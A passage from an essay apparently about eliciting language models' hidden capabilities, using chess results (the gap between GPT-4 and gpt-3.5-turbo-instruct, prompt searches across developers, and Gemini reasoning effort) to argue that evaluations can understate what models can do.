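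A sceptic could say that the early chess gaps came from an accident in one company's data and show little about elicitation in general. The gaps may have depended on both the chess games OpenAI selected for training and a chat interface that broke up the moves. Other developers' base models played about as badly as their chat models.

Later results support part of this objection. No experiment on another developer's general-purpose model has found that a game record alone would close a gap like the 400 Elo points between GPT-4 and gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. The prompt searches by Lesort and colleagues can't settle the matter because they gave every model a FEN and the legal moves.

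But smaller gaps have appeared in models from many companies. Prompt searches by Lesort and colleagues produced significant gains for models from Google, Alibaba and DeepSeek, but not for either of the two OpenAI models. Forfeits under the harness's rules also hid some of DeepSeek-R1's and Gemini 2.5 Pro's ability.

Even these results probably understate what the models can do. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite wrote only about 14 tokens per answer in its first test, so it had almost no room to reason. With the same starting prompt, the larger Gemini 3.5 Flash, set to medium effort, wrote about 944 tokens per answer and solved 55.4% of the puzzles, compared with Flash Lite's 26.3%. The models differ in more than effort, so the comparison doesn't show how much Flash Lite would gain from longer reasoning. The prompt searches didn't test this either, because they left its effort setting unchanged.

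PGN prompts do not reveal strong chess play in every language model. But evaluators rarely know what is unusual about a company's training data, so they can't easily predict which models will play well. Outsiders found the chess skill of gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct about three months before OpenAI disclosed that it had selected chess games for GPT-4's training.
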